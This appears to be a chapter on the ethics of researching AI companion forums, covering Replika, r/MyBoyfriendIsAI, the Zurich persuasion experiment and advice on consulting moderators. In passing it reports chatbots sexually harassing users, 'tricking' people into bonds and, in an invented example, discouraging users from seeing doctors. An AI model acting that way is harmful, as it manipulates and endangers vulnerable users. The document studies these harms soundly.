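Members may distrust even a study whose participants consented if a company helped run it and then used the results. Stanford researchers surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* reports that the researchers recruited participants by emailing a list of app users. One user had posted an invitation that came from Replika. The study's lead author also ran an educational AI company.

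The researchers collected the answers in late 2021 but did not publish them until January 2024. In between, users reported sexual harassment by their chatbots, and Replika removed erotic role-play so abruptly that forum moderators posted crisis hotlines. The company still promoted the study on social media, and its founder cited the suicide finding in interviews. When an apparent representative announced the results on the Replika forum, one user replied angrily that the app might have helped people in 2021 but had since become abusive. One reply does not show what most users thought, but the objection was sound because the company was using old results to promote a product that had changed.

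The sample also favoured people who had good experiences with Replika, because participants had to have used it for at least a month. The 30 accounts are still important, and a company's approval is no reason to dismiss them. But the study could not show how many other users the app had harmed.

Working with a company is sometimes the only way to reach users who never post on a forum. Researchers who work with one should keep the right to publish without its approval, and state who chose the people on the recruitment list. Every public summary should give the survey dates and product version. If the company's advertising leaves these out, the researchers should correct it publicly, including on the forum where users saw it.

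### Ridicule of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI have suffered more obviously from mockery than from research. After OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, one member wrote a farewell letter to her companion and posted it on the forum. A post about the letter went viral on X, where many people mocked her grief. Futurism's *Mourning Women Say OpenAI Killed Their AI Boyfriends* reported the mockery and added to it. It described users as "throwing fits", reproduced some of the letter, and concluded that "humanity is cooked".

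When the forum went viral, its membership almost doubled within days, according to metmerthe (2025) in *r/MyBoyfriendIsAI*. Some newcomers were probably looking for support, but moderators could not easily tell them from people who had come to laugh. Letting only vetted members comment keeps mockers out of a discussion but does not stop them from copying a post to another site.

Members also disagree with one another. The Cut's *mine is really alive* (2025) describes a forum split over members who say their AI partners are real, which others see as crossing a line. A researcher who consults only the moderators may therefore hear only one side. Publicity can make the split worse if members blame one another for making the forum look ridiculous.

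Coverage of the MIT-led study of the forum also shows how publicity can go wrong. The researchers wanted to reduce stigma, but *MIT studies AI romantic bonds in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI group* (Çıtak, 2025) began with one member's post about her companion. Its summary also repeated the misleading figure of 72.1% for the share of members without a human partner. PC Gamer's headline, *Folks falling for LLM chatbots often end up with AI girlfriends 'unintentionally'*, mentioned only girlfriends, although most of the forum's active users appear to be women.

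Researchers' own words can cause problems too. *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot* (Williams) quotes Constanze Albrecht, a graduate student who worked on the study, as saying that chatbots are emotionally intelligent enough to "trick people" into forming bonds. She added that this could happen to anyone, which makes the remark much kinder. Someone who chose to continue such a relationship might still object to being told that a machine had fooled them.

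No reaction to the study by the forum's members or moderators is documented. They may have welcomed it, disliked it or never read it, so nobody should cite the lack of a record as evidence of approval.

### Replies to "The Rise of Parasitic AI"

Some readers of Lopez's essay about awakened chatbot personalities questioned its treatment of users, but a later reply, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (nyxwrites, 2026), focused on the chatbots. nyxwrites praises Lopez for collecting the cases and giving other investigators a vocabulary to argue about, but disputes several of Lopez's conclusions.

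One dispute concerns "the Ache", a feeling that many of the chatbot personalities described. Lopez thought that independent reports of a feeling unfamiliar to humans might be evidence of sentience, but wanted to know whether the idea had just spread. According to the reply, the reports were not independent, because the models learned from much the same text and users were passing prompts between forums. It suggests asking models from before the trend neutral questions about the end of a chat and the start of the next. If they described the same feeling, copying from the forum posts could not explain it, but this would not prove that the models were conscious.

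The reply also rejects Lopez's argument that even a tiny chance that the personalities are persons could matter as much morally as millions of people. It objects that the same reasoning, with large enough numbers, could make household appliances morally important.

The proposed test would expose no forum members, a considerable advantage. However, the reply does not discuss the consent or privacy of the people Lopez studied, and it calls their attachments "often pathological" without any clinical assessment. Investigators should therefore not rely on technical critics to notice ethical problems. No response from the users whose accounts Lopez catalogued has been documented, and they may not know the essay exists.

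### When to approach moderators

Researchers should read a forum's rules before writing to its moderators, and write to them before collecting anything for close reading. By then they should have a protocol but still be willing to change it. They need permission before they post, comment or recruit. For a low-risk count of public posts, they can usually wait to contact the moderators until they have a draft, unless the forum requires approval.

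The first message should fit on one page, because moderators have little time. MacGregor's forum gets tens of thousands of comments a day. In the message, researchers should explain who is running and funding the study, which posts it covers and how moderators can object. They should avoid sending it in the days after a company changes or withdraws a model, when moderators are already looking after distressed members.

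| Stage | What moderators receive | What they can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before close reading | A one-page plan and a contact address | The timing, the wording of a notice, and access to restricted areas |
| Complete draft | The passages about the forum, with at least two weeks to reply | Factual errors, identifying details and unfair descriptions |
| A week before publication | The publication date and the press release | How the forum prepares for visitors |
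| After publication | A plain-language summary and the complaints procedure | Whether and where to post the summary |

### Whether to name the forum

Naming a forum in a study helps readers judge the evidence. For example, a forum's ban on discussing sentience could explain why the study found so little discussion of it. Naming the forum also helps members find the study and dispute it. But it shows hostile readers where to find those members, and it makes every disguised passage easier to trace.

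If a forum is small or little known, researchers should by default leave out its name and any details that would identify it, such as an exact membership figure or a distinctive rule. Hiding the name of a forum as well known as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI may achieve little, especially if the paper describes its rules. Researchers can name such a forum when reporting totals, but draw illustrative passages from several forums without saying which forum each came from. If the argument depends on both naming the forum and telling one person's story, researchers should ask that person for consent.

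Moderators should have a say in whether a study names their forum, but they may want publicity that some members fear. Even if moderators want the forum named, researchers should protect the people who wrote any sensitive passages in the study.

### Letting members comment on a draft

Moderators and a few members can spot mistakes in a draft that researchers miss. The invitation to review it should say that the researchers will consider every comment but make the final decision. Otherwise people may think they are approving the paper, and feel betrayed when an unwelcome finding remains.

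In an invented example, a draft reports that in 40 of 400 posts, members described a chatbot discouraging them from seeing a doctor. The moderators object that they recognise a woman from one of the disguised passages. They also say that 15 of the posts come from role-play threads, and they want the finding removed because it will attract mockery.

The researchers should remove or rewrite the passage at once, because the moderators have shown that the disguise failed. They should reread the 15 posts and, if the moderators are right, correct the total to 25. They should keep the finding, because future users need to know about the risk. To reduce the mockery, they can remove the forum's name from the press release and focus the headline on the chatbot's behaviour instead of the members.

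The researchers should record each requested change, their decision and the reason for it. If a serious disagreement remains, they can invite the moderators to publish a short reply alongside the paper. Commenters should receive only the disguised passages, because a moderator could use the originals to work out which members the paper describes.

### Press material and plain-language results

A press release needs the same checks as the paper, because many more people will read it. In the invented example, the headline "AI lovers shun doctors" would misreport the posts, which describe what chatbots wrote, not whether members avoided doctors. An accurate headline would be "Some chatbots discouraged users from seeking medical care, forum posts suggest". The release should give the figure as 25 of 400 posts and state near the top that this is a share of posts, not of users.

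A public summary of the study should not open with a member's story or include screenshots of their posts. Journalists will ask for someone to interview, and researchers should refer them only to people who have already agreed to talk to the press. Passing on a username would reveal the identity of someone the study had disguised. Researchers should also practise describing members aloud, since an offhand word can end up in a headline. If an article gets a figure wrong, they should ask for a correction and put the right figure on their own page.

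Members deserve a version of the results that they can understand without reading the paper. For the invented study, it could be this short:

> We read 400 public posts about AI companions. In 25 of them, people said a chatbot had discouraged them from seeing a doctor. We don't know how often this happens to users in general. Many other posts described comfort or friendship. You can write to the address below to ask a question, complain or have a post removed from our data.

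The researchers should offer this summary even if the findings are unflattering. They should ask the moderators before posting it, and answer questions for a few weeks without arguing with people who remain angry.

### Complaints and withdrawals

The r/changemyview moderators complained to the university and got a reply from the body that had reviewed the study. A committee that reviewed a study has a reason to defend its decision, so someone else should handle complaints about it. Before the study begins, an independent investigator can ask an outside reviewer to take on this role, and then print the reviewer's contact details in the publication.

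Gilbert points out that ethics boards cannot learn the customs of every forum in advance, which makes it more important that they listen when a community reports harm. Whoever receives a complaint should acknowledge it within a few days and find out what the person complaining wants. If a passage exposes someone, the researchers should take it down immediately and investigate afterwards. They should correct factual errors publicly. An objection to the whole study takes longer to assess, but the person who raised it should get a reasoned answer, not just a statement that the board approved the study.

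Retraction is sometimes right, for instance if the researchers broke a promise to participants or cannot remove identifying material any other way. But it also takes away findings that might help people, and it cannot recall copies people have already made. Researchers should not retract accurate work that carefully protects participants only because it is unpopular.

After a deceptive study, researchers should contact the people affected and let them withdraw their data. Soon after the Zurich team apologised, MacGregor said it was still unclear whether anyone would notify all the users who had interacted with the accounts. Gilbert argues that a team able to send thousands of automated comments can also send automated explanations. Her laboratory's software, Bartleby, notifies people after a study that researchers used their data and lets them remove it. She advises against using it for every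 low-risk study, because people would tire of the messages. On a companion forum, a private message could also reveal someone's membership to the people they live with, so a public notice is usually safer unless the study was high-risk.

### Keeping researchers safe

Angry people can threaten researchers as well as forum members, even on a forum that is not hostile. MacGregor removed a death threat from the discussion of the Zurich experiment. The moderators knew the principal investigator's name but kept it private and deleted speculation about it. Some members objected, but this protected the researchers, and people could still complain because the university also knew who the researchers were.

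Gilbert thinks some other researchers can justifiably hide their identity, such as a trans researcher studying transphobia, who could face harassment. Most researchers studying companion forums can safely give their names, but they should use a work address shared by the team and keep home addresses and family details offline. At least two people should take turns reading replies, so that no one person has to read all the abuse. The team should save threats, report them to their institution and the police, and never publish a critic's username in response.

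### Whether consultation lets people suppress findings

Consultation can give people with something to hide a chance to interfere. Moderators may want to protect the forum's reputation, and a company may threaten to sue or quickly change its chatbot so that nobody can repeat a test. Some moderators also represent the people at risk poorly. 404 Media found that some had quietly banned users they considered deluded, and those moderators should not decide whether anyone may study what happened to the users they banned.

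Gilbert is glad that Reddit supported the r/changemyview moderators, but she hesitates to give Reddit much control over research because some studies will reveal harm the company causes. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemns the Zurich experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) and warns that companies have used earlier scandals to justify restricting research while continuing to experiment on their own users. Deceptive studies therefore make it harder for other researchers to investigate those companies.

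In the Zurich case, the community also successfully opposed publication. The moderators argued that publishing the study would reward the researchers and invite more experiments, while the university argued that the findings were too important to suppress. The moderators had the better argument, because the researchers had obtained the results by deceiving people and other studies provided evidence on AI persuasion. That reasoning does not apply to a researcher who finds evidence of harm in public posts and has protected the people who wrote them.

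Researchers can limit interference by deciding what they will publish before they consult anyone. A dated protocol makes it obvious if a finding is later dropped, and a record of requested changes shows who asked for its removal. Moderators and members should see the draft early enough to correct it. A company needs to see only the factual claims about its product. A few days is enough time for it to reply, unless it needs longer to fix an urgent danger. It should not receive members' posts, because it may be able to match them to customer accounts.

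If there is evidence that moderators would destroy records or retaliate against members who complained, researchers should not warn the moderators. Researchers can instead show the draft to former members or to people with AI companions elsewhere, and let the moderators reply once the evidence is secure.
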